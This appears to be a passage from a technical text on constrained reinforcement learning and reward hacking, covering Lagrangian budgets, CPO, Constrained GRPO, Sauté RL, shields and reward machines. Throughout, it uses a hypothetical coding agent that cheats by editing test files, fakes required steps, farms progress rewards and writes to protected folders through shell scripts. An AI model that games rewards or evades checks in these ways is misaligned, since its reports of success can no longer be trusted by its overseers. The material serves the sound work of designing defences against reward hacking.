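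### Reward, cost and a budget

The standard formulation is the *constrained Markov decision process*, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The constrained version adds a cost to each step and a limit on the expected total, as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out:

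$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $J_R(\pi)$ is its average return over many rollouts, $J_C(\pi)$ is its average total cost, and $d$ is the budget. The cost can be anything the designer can measure, such as the number of edited test files or a trained model's estimate of how likely a rollout is to be an exploit.

Suppose the coding agent can handle each task in two ways. Cheating gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while honest work gives a reward of 0.6 and no cost. If the agent cheats with probability $p$, its average reward is $0.6 + 0.4p$ and its average cost is $p$. With a budget of 0.1 for the average cost, never cheating is allowed but earns only 0.60. The best policy cheats on 10% of tasks and earns 0.64, so training that works perfectly teaches the agent to cheat that often.

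The violations also don't have to be spread evenly. Suppose honest work earns 0.9 on nine tasks out of ten and 0.1 on the tenth, which is much harder. The best policy within the same budget is honest on every easy task and cheats on every hard one. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports something similar in a simulated double pendulum. Two standard methods learned to meet the limit on average by favouring performance from some starting positions and safety from others.

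### How training finds the price

To turn the constrained problem into one that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle, the designer combines the reward and the cost in a single expression, the *Lagrangian*:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount by which each unit of cost lowers $\mathcal{L}$. This expression represents the original problem if $\lambda$ is chosen by an opponent who sees the policy and then minimises $\mathcal{L}$. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and the opponent can lower $\mathcal{L}$ without limit by raising $\lambda$. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $J_R$. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest reward within the budget.

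Training alternates between two steps. It first holds $\lambda$ fixed and improves the policy on the reward $R - \lambda C$, which is an ordinary penalty. (The term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so it makes no difference here.) It then updates the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\hat J_C - d)\big)$$

$\hat J_C$ is the average cost of the latest batch of rollouts and $\alpha$ is the step size. The update raises $\lambda$ when the average cost is over budget and lowers it when the cost is under budget. The maximum keeps $\lambda$ from becoming negative, because a negative $\lambda$ would reward the agent for violations.

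In the example, cheating earns $1 - \lambda$ after the penalty, so any $\lambda$ above 0.4 makes honest work better. Substituting the example's numbers gives

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.6 + 0.1\lambda + (0.4 - \lambda)\,p$$

If the multiplier is below 0.4, the best policy always cheats, and if it is above 0.4, the best policy never does. At exactly 0.4, the Lagrangian equals 0.64 for every $p$, so the correct multiplier gives the agent no reason to cheat 10% of the time rather than never or always.

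This is why the multiplier can oscillate. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\lambda$ starts at 0.395, and the agent adapts fully each time $\lambda$ changes. The agent cheats on every task, which exceeds the budget by 0.9, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.09 to 0.485. The agent then stops cheating, and $\lambda$ falls by only 0.01 per round. After nine rounds without cheating, $\lambda$ is back at 0.395 and the agent cheats on every task again.

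Over those ten rounds, the agent cheats 10% of the time on average, which exactly meets the budget. But the designer has to release one checkpoint, and one in ten checkpoints always cheats. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) makes this objection to Lagrangian training of language models. The guarantee from Lagrangian training holds only for an average, and nobody can usefully average the parameters of a large model.

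Real policies change gradually, so the cheating rate swings up and down instead of jumping. The multiplier rises until the cheating rate falls to the budget, so it is highest just as the agent starts to comply. This pushes the cheating rate well below the budget, the multiplier falls, and cheating eventually returns.

Several methods damp these swings. A PID controller, a standard tool in engineering, also responds to the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances so that the controller can cancel them. When Sootla and colleagues tested a PID version, training became more stable, but the final policies were about as safe as with the plain update. This makes sense because both versions enforce the same limit on average cost.

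Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the jump with a smooth response. Whenever the result lies between 0 and a chosen maximum, their multiplier satisfies

$$\lambda = \beta\,(c + m - d)$$

where $c$ is the average cost, $m$ is another average that gives more weight to rollouts with a high penalised return, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the price responds. In the example, $\lambda = 0.4$ gives cheating and honest work the same penalised return, so $m$ equals $c$. The cheating rate then balances at $0.05 + 0.2/\beta$, which is 10% if $\beta$ is 4 but 15% if $\beta$ is 2. To hit the budget exactly, the designer has to know the right $\beta$, and the formula for it contains the correct multiplier, which is what training was supposed to find. The method still did well on HASARD, a benchmark of simulated tasks with a first-person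 camera view. It scored higher than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while keeping its average cost within budget.

### Constrained Policy Optimization and its guarantee

Achiam and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) in 2017 because a learned multiplier lets the agent break the limit while the price is still adjusting. CPO calculates a new price from scratch at every update. It looks for the change to the policy that raises the reward most while meeting two conditions:

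- The estimated cost after the update is within the budget.
- The new policy is close to the old one. CPO measures the distance by the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions, and caps it at $\delta$.

If no such change exists, CPO takes a step that only lowers the cost.

In simulated robot tasks, CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while the learned multiplier often over- or under-corrected. In one task, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, at about iteration 350. The penalty needed to enforce the limit then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust, and the cost spiked. A coding agent that suddenly discovers an exploit could cause the same problem. Fixed penalties were also hard to set for this robot. A penalty of 1 led to very high costs, and a penalty of 5 stopped it from learning to earn any reward.

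CPO's guarantee is weaker than its name suggests. If the policy before an update is $\pi_k$, Achiam and colleagues prove that the next one satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the bound allows the cost to exceed the budget by about 1,400. An agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever has a total discounted cost of only 100, so in this case the bound rules out nothing. It also applies to an idealised update, whereas the working algorithm relies on approximations and samples. CPO's good record in the experiments is better evidence for it than the theorem is.

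*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on CPO, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that CPO is more complex to implement than the Lagrangian approach. Recent work on language models has mostly used multipliers or penalties instead.

### Budgets for language models

Safe RLHF, a 2023 method for training on human preferences, uses one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. It maximises average helpfulness while limiting average harm. The harm score can be negative, so very safe responses can offset unsafe ones in the average. For example, three responses with harm scores of −2, −2 and +3 average −0.33, which is within a limit of 0.

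*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". Near the end of its Safe RLHF run, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe. The paper's method replaces every negative harm score with 0 before averaging, so the three responses above average 1, which exceeds the limit. With this change, only a few responses per batch remained unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead averages first and then applies a fixed penalty to any excess over the limit, so the same three responses would incur no penalty.

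The main method for GRPO is Constrained GRPO, from *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026). The designer defines each violation as a yes-or-no signal and sets the highest acceptable rate, such as 1%. Each requirement has its own multiplier, which adapts during training.

Subtracting $\lambda C$ from the reward before comparing the rollouts in a group works poorly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, which depends on $\lambda$. Once the cost dominates the total, doubling $\lambda$ roughly doubles both the differences between rollouts and the standard deviation, so the advantages barely change. Girgis and colleagues therefore compute separate advantages for the reward and each cost, much as NVIDIA's GDPO does, and combine them with weights that add up to 1.

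Normalising reward and cost separately within each group changes what the multiplier means. Suppose a group contains one cheating rollout that earns 1 and seven honest ones that earn 0.6. The cheating rollout has an advantage of +2.65 on both reward and cost, so cheating becomes less likely as soon as the cost has the larger weight. The same would hold if the honest rollouts earned 0.3. The break-even multiplier is no longer 0.4, but the designer doesn't need to know the new value because the multiplier adapts to the violation rate.

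### A gate, fixed weights and adaptive multipliers compared

Girgis and colleagues tested the alternatives on NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark. Its overall score is already a gate. An at-fault collision, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction or running a red light reduces the score for a scene to 0, and otherwise the score reflects progress, comfort and similar qualities. They trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters in several ways, all with GRPO:

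| Training | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | No at-fault collision, real scenes | Stayed in the drivable area, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 95.3% | 78.9% |
| Gated score as the reward | 0.612 | 0.381 | 89.7% | 80.0% |
| Fixed weights, chosen from the model's weaknesses | 0.623 | 0.385 | 93.2% | 76.5% |
| Adaptive multipliers | 0.774 | 0.516 | 95.7% | 92.8% |

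The gate did worse than the multipliers on the same score that it used as the reward. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the loss of signal when violations reduce the reward to 0. That can't fully explain the result if the training scenes resembled these, because an average score of 0.651 means that the model was already passing the gate in at least 65% of them.

The gated model also made more progress along the route and had more at-fault collisions, which points to another weakness of gating. A run with a collision earns no reward, but the agent can still gain on average by risking one. As with a brevity bonus that depends on success, a 10% higher score for driving faster makes up for losing about 9% of successful runs.

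Using multipliers didn't keep violations within the set limits either. The target was 99% compliance with each requirement, but the model left the drivable area in 7.2% of the real scenes. The test scenes were harder than most of the training scenes, and meeting a limit in training doesn't guarantee meeting it elsewhere.

In a second experiment, on school mathematics, Girgis and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for short answers and made correctness a constraint. The model answered 88.7% of questions correctly, using an average of 257 tokens. With NVIDIA's GDPO, it used 127 tokens but answered 76.8% correctly. Requiring a minimum rate of correct answers is another way to stop an agent from sacrificing accuracy for an easier reward.

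Researchers have since applied Constrained GRPO to other kinds of agents. *SafeDojo* (2026) adapts it to robots that follow spoken or written instructions, and *GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a simulated family doctor. The agent questions a patient, orders tests and then either treats the patient or refers them to a specialist. The constraints limit missed referrals, unnecessary referrals and spending on tests.

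| Training of a 7-billion-parameter model | Correct diagnosis | Missed referrals | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% |
| GRPO, costs included in the reward | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% |
| Constrained GRPO | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% |

Constrained GRPO missed 165 of the 201 test patients who needed a referral, and ordinary GRPO missed 168, a difference too small to mean much. Chen and colleagues capped the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable, and they concede that the method gives no formal guarantee. A multiplier stuck at its cap is a fixed penalty, which can't enforce the budget if doing so requires a larger penalty.

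### A budget for each rollout

An average limit is unsuitable if every single rollout has to comply. Sauté RL, the method that Sootla and colleagues propose, gives each rollout its own budget and includes the amount left in the state. (The name is short for "safety augmented".)

Suppose the coding agent may use at most 30 minutes of a shared server per task. The remaining budget $z$ starts at $d = 30$, and each step subtracts the cost $c_t$ of the latest action:

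$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}, \qquad z_0 = d$$

The discount $\gamma_c$ was 1 in the experiments, so this is plain subtraction. After two 12-minute test runs, $z$ is 6. A third run would bring it to −6, and from then on the agent would receive a large penalty $n$ at every step instead of its normal reward.

The agent has to know $z$ to act sensibly. With the same files and the same bug, another 12-minute run is fine if 18 minutes remain but violates the constraint if only 6 minutes remain. When Sootla and colleagues hid $z$ from the agent in the double-pendulum task, it became too cautious, left much of its budget unused and performed worse. A language model could receive the remaining budget in its prompt.

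Sootla and colleagues prove that if some policy has a finite expected cost under an infinite penalty, then the best such policy stays within the budget with probability 1. In practice, the penalty $n$ has to be finite. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 led to more of them, probably because such large numbers disrupt training.

The Sauté RL paper evaluated each method on 100 rollouts from each of five training runs. On a pendulum task, the Sauté versions of three algorithms never exceeded the safety budget, while the Lagrangian versions and CPO sometimes did. On a harder navigation task, a few Sauté rollouts also exceeded it. Sauté doesn't prevent violations during training, because the agent has to incur the penalty to learn from it.

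For a coding agent with only an outcome reward, Sauté RL is close to a gate that gives a negative reward for a violation, plus a counter of the remaining budget that the agent can read. If the agent also receives rewards along the way, it keeps those from before the budget ran out. The penalty then has to outweigh anything the agent could gain by breaking the limit near the end.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, apply the same idea to an already trained language model. Their system tracks a safety budget as the model generates text, and a small trained network helps choose between possible continuations. They prove that an exact solution would be safe with probability 1, but the working system relies on a learned estimate and a limited search. Its measured safety rate was 100% for a model that already had safety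 training and 91.04% for one that didn't.

### Limits on the chance of a violation

A designer who can't rule out violations altogether can limit how likely a rollout is to go over budget:

$$P(C > d) \le \eta$$

Here $\eta$ is the highest acceptable probability of a violation. If the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, limiting the average cost is equivalent, because the average is the probability of a violation. With graded costs, the two limits can differ greatly. A hundred rollouts with a cost of 1 each have the same average as 99 with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 100. If the limit is 10 per rollout, only the second set contains a violation.

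Another option is to limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst few rollouts. When Sootla and colleagues tried this, it failed on a robot arm task. It was competitive on the navigation tasks, but a significant number of rollouts still went over budget.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) limits the chance that training produces a model whose average harm is too high. A designer could be 95% confident that a model's average harm is within the limit, and the model could still give a harmful response to one prompt in ten.

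### What each method does when no policy can comply

| | Gate | Fixed penalty | Adaptive multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it guarantees | A violation that the checker detects earns no reward | Each unit of cost lowers the reward by $\lambda$ | In theory, the average cost meets the budget once training has converged |
| What it still permits | Taking risks when compliant attempts pay well enough | Violations that gain more than $\lambda$ | Violations up to the budget, and more during training |
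| What the designer must tune | The condition and its strictness | $\lambda$, again whenever the rewards change | The budget, the step size, the starting price and any cap |
| If no policy can comply | Every rollout earns 0 and the agent learns nothing | The agent makes the best trade it can at that price | The price rises until cost outweighs everything else, or reaches its cap |

The last row matters even for reasonable budgets, because a faulty checker can make them impossible to meet. Suppose the checker in the earlier example wrongly flags 20% of honest rollouts, and the budget is still 0.1. An agent that always works honestly then has an average cost of 0.2, which is over budget. If the checker never flags an idle agent, the best policy is to do nothing on half of the tasks, which lowers the cost to 0.1 and the reward to 0.3. If it also flags 20% of idle rollouts, no policy complies.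 The multiplier then rises at every update, and the task reward gradually loses its influence on the policy.

With a gate, the same checker would only reduce the average reward for honest work from 0.6 to 0.48. Cheating would still earn 0, so the agent would keep working. With a fixed penalty of 0.5, honest work and cheating would both earn 0.5 and idling would earn no more than 0, so the designer would need to raise the penalty slightly to break the tie.

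With a budget of zero, the multiplier $\lambda$ can also never fall, because measured violations can't be negative and so their average can't be under budget. This is harmless in the original example, where $\lambda$ rises past 0.4, cheating stops, and $\lambda$ stays where it is. But every later false alarm raises it further. A gate is simpler for a rule such as leaving the test files alone, while a multiplier suits quantities that the designer can tolerate in moderation, such as server time or over-length responses.

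### Limiting departure from a trusted policy

All of these methods require the designer to know what to count as a violation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that constrained reinforcement learning only moves the difficulty from writing a reward to writing constraints. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, similarly argues that an agent can satisfy every constraint and still exploit a faulty reward. Laidlaw and colleagues instead limit how far the agent may depart from a *base policy* that the designer already trusts.

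Their definition of reward hacking has two parts. First, the proxy reward must correlate positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy produces, which excludes rewards that were never reasonable stand-ins. Second, a policy trained on the proxy must earn less true reward than the base policy. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw describes the base policy as the kind of behavior the designer had in mind when writing the reward.

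One test case is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true objective is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. In normal driving, the two are correlated. The self-driving cars learned to block the slip roads, which let the traffic already on the motorway go faster while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Ordinary drivers almost never do this, so the correlation seen in normal driving didn't apply.

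Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the true reward changes:

$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each $\Delta J$ is the new policy's average reward minus the base policy's, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. The correlation between the two rewards is $r$. The *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy in the states it visits and the actions it takes there. It grows very large when the new policy often does something that the base policy rarely does. To make the right-hand side as large as possible, training maximises

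$$J_{\text{proxy}} - w\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad w = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

A coding agent's base policy might solve 50% of tasks honestly, fail on 49% and cheat on 1%. The proxy reward is 1 for passing tests, and the true reward is 1 only for an honest solution. Treating each rollout as a single choice gives a correlation of 0.98 between the two rewards and a $w$ of about 0.1.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward | $\chi^2$ | Proxy reward minus penalty |
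|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Always solves the task honestly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Always cheats | 1 | 0 | 99 | 0.02 |

The last two policies receive the same proxy reward but different penalties, even though the penalty's definition doesn't specify what counts as cheating. For the honest policy, the theorem guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.40.

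Training on human preferences usually limits departure using the KL divergence between the two policies' choices of action, which differs from Laidlaw and colleagues' method in two ways. First, the KL divergence grows much more slowly for rare behavior. In the table, it would be 0.7 for the honest policy and 4.6 for the cheating one. Second, it compares only the actions, not where they lead. In a simulation of insulin treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changed the actions but took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The second difference disappears for a chatbot that gives a single response.

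They tested both kinds of limit in five environments. Each figure is the true reward, and higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no limit | KL limit on actions | $\chi^2$ limit on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
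| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every agent ended up far worse than its base policy without a limit, but better than it with the $\chi^2$ limit. However, these results are for the best of several penalty strengths, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose by looking at the true reward. A designer in practice can't do that, and can't calculate $w$ either, because $r$ also depends on the true reward. The $\chi^2$ limit did well over a wider range of strengths than the KL limit on actions, so a rough guess at the strength is less risky.

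The base policy also limits how well the method can perform. In the pandemic simulation, the agent achieved only about a tenth of the possible improvement, since a good policy there may have to be very different from the base policy. The method penalises a clever new solution as much as a new exploit if the base policy produces both equally rarely.

The penalty is even less effective when the base policy already cheats. If the base policy cheated as often as it solved tasks honestly, always cheating and always solving them honestly would have the same $\chi^2$, so the penalty would give the agent no reason to prefer either. This is a practical concern for coding agents, whose base policy is usually the model before reinforcement learning. For a base policy that cheats 33% of the time, like the agents in Vaid's first round, always cheating has a $\chi^2$ of only about 2, compared with 99 in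 the example.

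## Ending episodes, blocking actions and requiring steps in order

Most methods so far change the reward for a finished rollout. A designer can also intervene while the agent is working, by ending the attempt at the first violation, blocking the violating action, or rewarding a step only if the agent has completed the earlier ones.

### Ending the attempt at the first violation

Suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 1 for each step of a 20-step episode, and any violation ends the episode. A robot that breaks a rule on its first step earns 1 instead of 20. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty, because the robot loses the reward for the remaining steps.

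If each step has a cost, the same rule makes breaking the rule the better choice:

| Reward | Violates on step 1 | Finishes all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per step | 1 | 20 |
| −1 per step | −1 | −20 |
| −1 per step, 10 for success | −1 | −10 |
| −1 per step, 25 for success | −1 | 5 |

Finishing is worthwhile only if the bonus exceeds 19, or 38 if the agent succeeds only half the time. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small environments for testing learning algorithms, includes one in which every step earns −1 and the best policy is to end the episode early. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) warns that earlier work had underemphasized the danger of combining termination with negative rewards.

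A common fix is to add a constant to the reward at every step so that none is negative. This works for a robot that should keep walking, but not for an agent that should finish a task. If the constant turns a reward of −1 per step into +0.5, an agent that finishes in 20 steps earns 10, and one that stalls for 200 steps earns 100.

When a task has an end, it is safer to give a violation its own final reward, lower than the reward for the worst honest attempt. For example, the coding agent gets −0.1 for editing a test file.

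### Cutting future reward by degrees

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) proposes ending the episode whenever the agent violates a constraint. In *CaT* (2024), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues tried this on a simulated four-legged robot with more than 60 constraints, including limits on joint torque and foot force, and the robot earned a reward of 0. They suggest that an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so it never receives feedback to learn from.

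Their method, Constraints as Terminations, removes only part of the future reward:

$$\sum_t \left(\prod_{t'=0}^{t} \gamma\,(1-\delta_{t'})\right) r_t, \qquad \delta = \max_i \; p_i \cdot \min\left(\frac{c_i}{c_i^{\max}},\, 1\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is how far the robot exceeds limit $i$ (0 if it doesn't), $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent excess, and $p_i$ is the largest share of future reward that the violation can remove. Suppose each of ten steps earns 1, $\gamma$ is 1, and the robot violates a limit on step 5, with $\delta = 0.25$. It earns 4 over the first four steps and 0.75 on each of the other six, for a total of 8.5. The simulation continues after the violation, so the robot can learn to recover.

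Chane-Sane and colleagues set $p_i$ to 1 for collisions and excessive foot force. For the other constraints, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. On flat ground, the robot earned a reward of 682.9 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, while a method that uses penalties earned 593.2 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. When the researchers set every $p_i$ to 1, the robot again learned nothing.

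The torque limit is not a hard constraint, because an agent that loses a quarter of its future reward for violating it still gains if the violation raises that reward by more than a third before the deduction.

The prospect of losing future reward can also make an agent overly cautious. On a real obstacle course, the robot often would not climb stairs sideways and succeeded in only 42.5% of attempts. Chane-Sane and colleagues then made following the commanded speed a constraint too, so that standing still was a violation. Success rose to 85%, but the share of time over the torque limit rose from 0.3% to 1.8%.

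Termination also differs from a budget on average cost because it depends on how violations are spread across rollouts. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a version in which the chance of continuing falls exponentially with the total amount of violation. Two rollouts with 5 units of violation apiece each have a 0.7% chance of surviving, while a pair with 0 and 10 units has an average chance of about 50%. Both pairs have the same average cost, but termination favours the pair with all the violations in one rollout.

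### What later robots needed

Constraints as Terminations assumes that rewards are never negative. *SoloParkour* (2024), which trained a legged robot to cross obstacles using a camera, meets this condition by adding 0.5 to the reward at every step and raising any total that is still negative to 0.

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, explain that individual penalties cause trouble too, because the factor $1-\delta$ shrinks them along with the rewards. Breaking a limit therefore reduces the agent's penalty for wasting power. Suppose a robot on rough ground earns 0.1 for its task and loses 0.6 for power use. Its reward is −0.5, and a violation with $\delta = 0.25$ raises that to −0.375. Verma's search agent had the same flaw, since a wrong answer cancelled its search penalties.

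They replace each penalty with a reward that falls towards 0 as the behavior gets worse. In the example, the robot could earn up to 0.6 for saving power and nothing for wasting it, so a violation could only lower its reward. In simulated lunar gravity, their robot never broke a hard limit, and it spent up to ten times less time over the soft limits than a robot trained without constraints. That comparison tests the constraints as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the change to the penalties contributed.

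A different problem arises when a task has several phases. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated spacecraft to approach a piece of tumbling debris, grip it between two arms and stop its rotation. Because $\delta$ depends on the largest recent excess anywhere in the task, a large excess in a rough phase can make the penalty for small violations in a delicate phase very small. If the largest excess is 100 newtons and $p_i$ is 0.25, an excess of 2 newtons during the grip removes only 0.5% of the future reward. The paper splits the constraint into a loose limit that always applies and a tight one that applies only during contact, each with its own scale.

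### Blocking actions with a shield

The designer needs to stop an action before it happens if it would cause damage that must not occur even once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) does this with a *shield*, a program that checks each action against a formal rule. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace any unsafe action the agent chooses.

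One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. These rules are written in temporal logic, a language for statements about what must always hold or what must happen next.

The shield also needs a model of the environment. The model can be crude, but it has to include everything that might really happen. In the tank model, water leaves at 0 to 1 litre per second, and enters at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open. The model omits the agent's energy use because the rule doesn't depend on it.

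An algorithm then treats the problem as a game against the worst environment that the model allows. It finds every situation from which some sequence of actions is certain to avoid a violation, and the shield permits only actions that lead to such situations. For example, the shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening it would not immediately break a rule, but the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres and take the level past 99, where an overflow is possible under the model.

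The guarantee applies during training as well as afterwards, however badly the agent has learned. It has three limits:

- **The model has to be right.** If water could enter at 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the tank. The proof makes no promise once the environment has done something that the model excludes.
- **The shield has to stay on.** If it replaces an unsafe action and the agent receives the reward for the replacement, the agent has no reason to stop choosing the unsafe one. Penalising the original choice helps, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions.
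- **The rule can only forbid things.** A shield of this kind can't require the agent to fix the bug eventually. *Follow the STARs* (2025) extends shielding to a broader class of rules that includes such requirements.

In the driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielding sped up learning in the water tank task and left performance in an Atari game unchanged.

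A shield is harder to build for a coding agent. If the agent edits files through a tool that takes a file path, a program can refuse any path in the test folder. But a shell command can run a script that writes anywhere. A shield whose model covers everything a script might do would have to forbid most scripts, and one with a looser model would miss some writes to the test folder. Read-only permissions on that folder avoid the problem because the operating system checks each write, whichever command caused it.

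Designers can also block an exploit by limiting what the agent's actions can do. The debris-capture spacecraft could have used its arms to grab the target and pull it closer instead of flying up to it. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues multiply each arm command by a number that is near 0 when the spacecraft is far from the target and rises as it approaches. They also reward stopping the target's rotation only once the arms have a proper grip. The policy succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials. The grip became unreliable only when they removed both the limit on the arms and the grip condition on the reward.

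### Reward machines

Making one payment depend on a proper grip enforces a sequence of two steps. For longer sequences, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the *reward machine*. It consists of a few stages, rules for moving between them, and a reward for each move. If $u_t$ is the current stage and $\sigma_t$ is the set of events that have just happened, then

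$$u_{t+1} = T(u_t, \sigma_t), \qquad r_t = \rho(u_t, \sigma_t)$$

A separate *labelling function* decides which events have happened. A later paper, *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of a robot that has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. Picking up the coffee moves the reward machine from the first stage to the second. Reaching the office earns a reward of 1 in the second stage and nothing in the first. Breaking a decoration ends the episode with no reward.

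Suppose the coding agent must reproduce a bug, edit the code, run the tests and submit, in that order. A reward machine for this could have four working stages:

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A script triggers the bug in the original code | Reproduced | 0 |
| Reproduced | The agent edits the code | Edited | 0 |
| Edited | The script and all the tests pass | Tested | 0 |
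| Tested | The agent edits the code again | Edited | 0 |
| Tested | The agent submits | Ended | 1 |
| Any other stage | The agent submits | Ended | 0 |
| Any stage | The agent edits a test file | Ended | 0 |

Any event not in the table leaves the stage unchanged. If an agent edits the code first, it stays at Start until it restores the original code and reproduces the bug. The rule in the fourth row prevents the agent from testing one version and submitting another.

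The reward depends on the steps the agent took as well as the final files. One agent might reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix, while another guesses the same fix and submits it immediately. Their repositories could be identical, but the first earns 1 and the second earns 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning works once the agent's state includes both the environment and the stage, because the stage records the relevant history. A language model can often work out the stage if its whole transcript is in view, but a checker can't do so from the final repository alone.

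A reward machine has a fixed number of stages, so it can't count without limit. It can enforce "at most three submissions" by using one stage per submission, but it can't check that the agent ran the tests exactly as many times as it edited the code.

### Steps performed in name only

A reward machine is only as reliable as its labelling function. If any script that prints the reported error counts as reproducing the bug, the agent can write one line that prints the error. If any call to the test program counts as testing, the agent can call it only to list the tests, without running them.

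The designer can make the first step harder to fake by running the agent's script on three versions of the code:

| Script | Original code | Original plus a comment | Reference repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the bug | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Always prints the error | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Fails only if the file is unchanged | Fails | Passes | Passes |

Only the honest script has the right pattern. For the testing step, the environment can run the tests itself and record the result. In both cases the label depends on an effect that a program can measure, not on how the agent words its command.

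Even a genuine step can be useless, because the machine can't make the agent learn from it. For example, the agent might reproduce the bug properly, ignore the output and then guess at a fix.

Rewarding each stage separately can also make the agent short-sighted. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested a method that trains a separate policy for each move between stages. In the coffee example, an agent trained this way can learn to go to the nearest coffee machine even if using a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter. Similarly, a coding agent might write the script that reproduces the bug soonest, even if a script that took longer to write would reveal the cause.

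### Paying for progress without changing the goal

The machine above gives no reward until the agent has completed all four stages. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing each one, it earns a reward about 6% of the time. Adding a reward of 0.1 whenever the agent reaches Tested would make rewards more frequent, but the agent could then collect them repeatedly by alternating between trivial edits and test runs. Twenty rounds would earn 2, twice the reward for submitting a repair.

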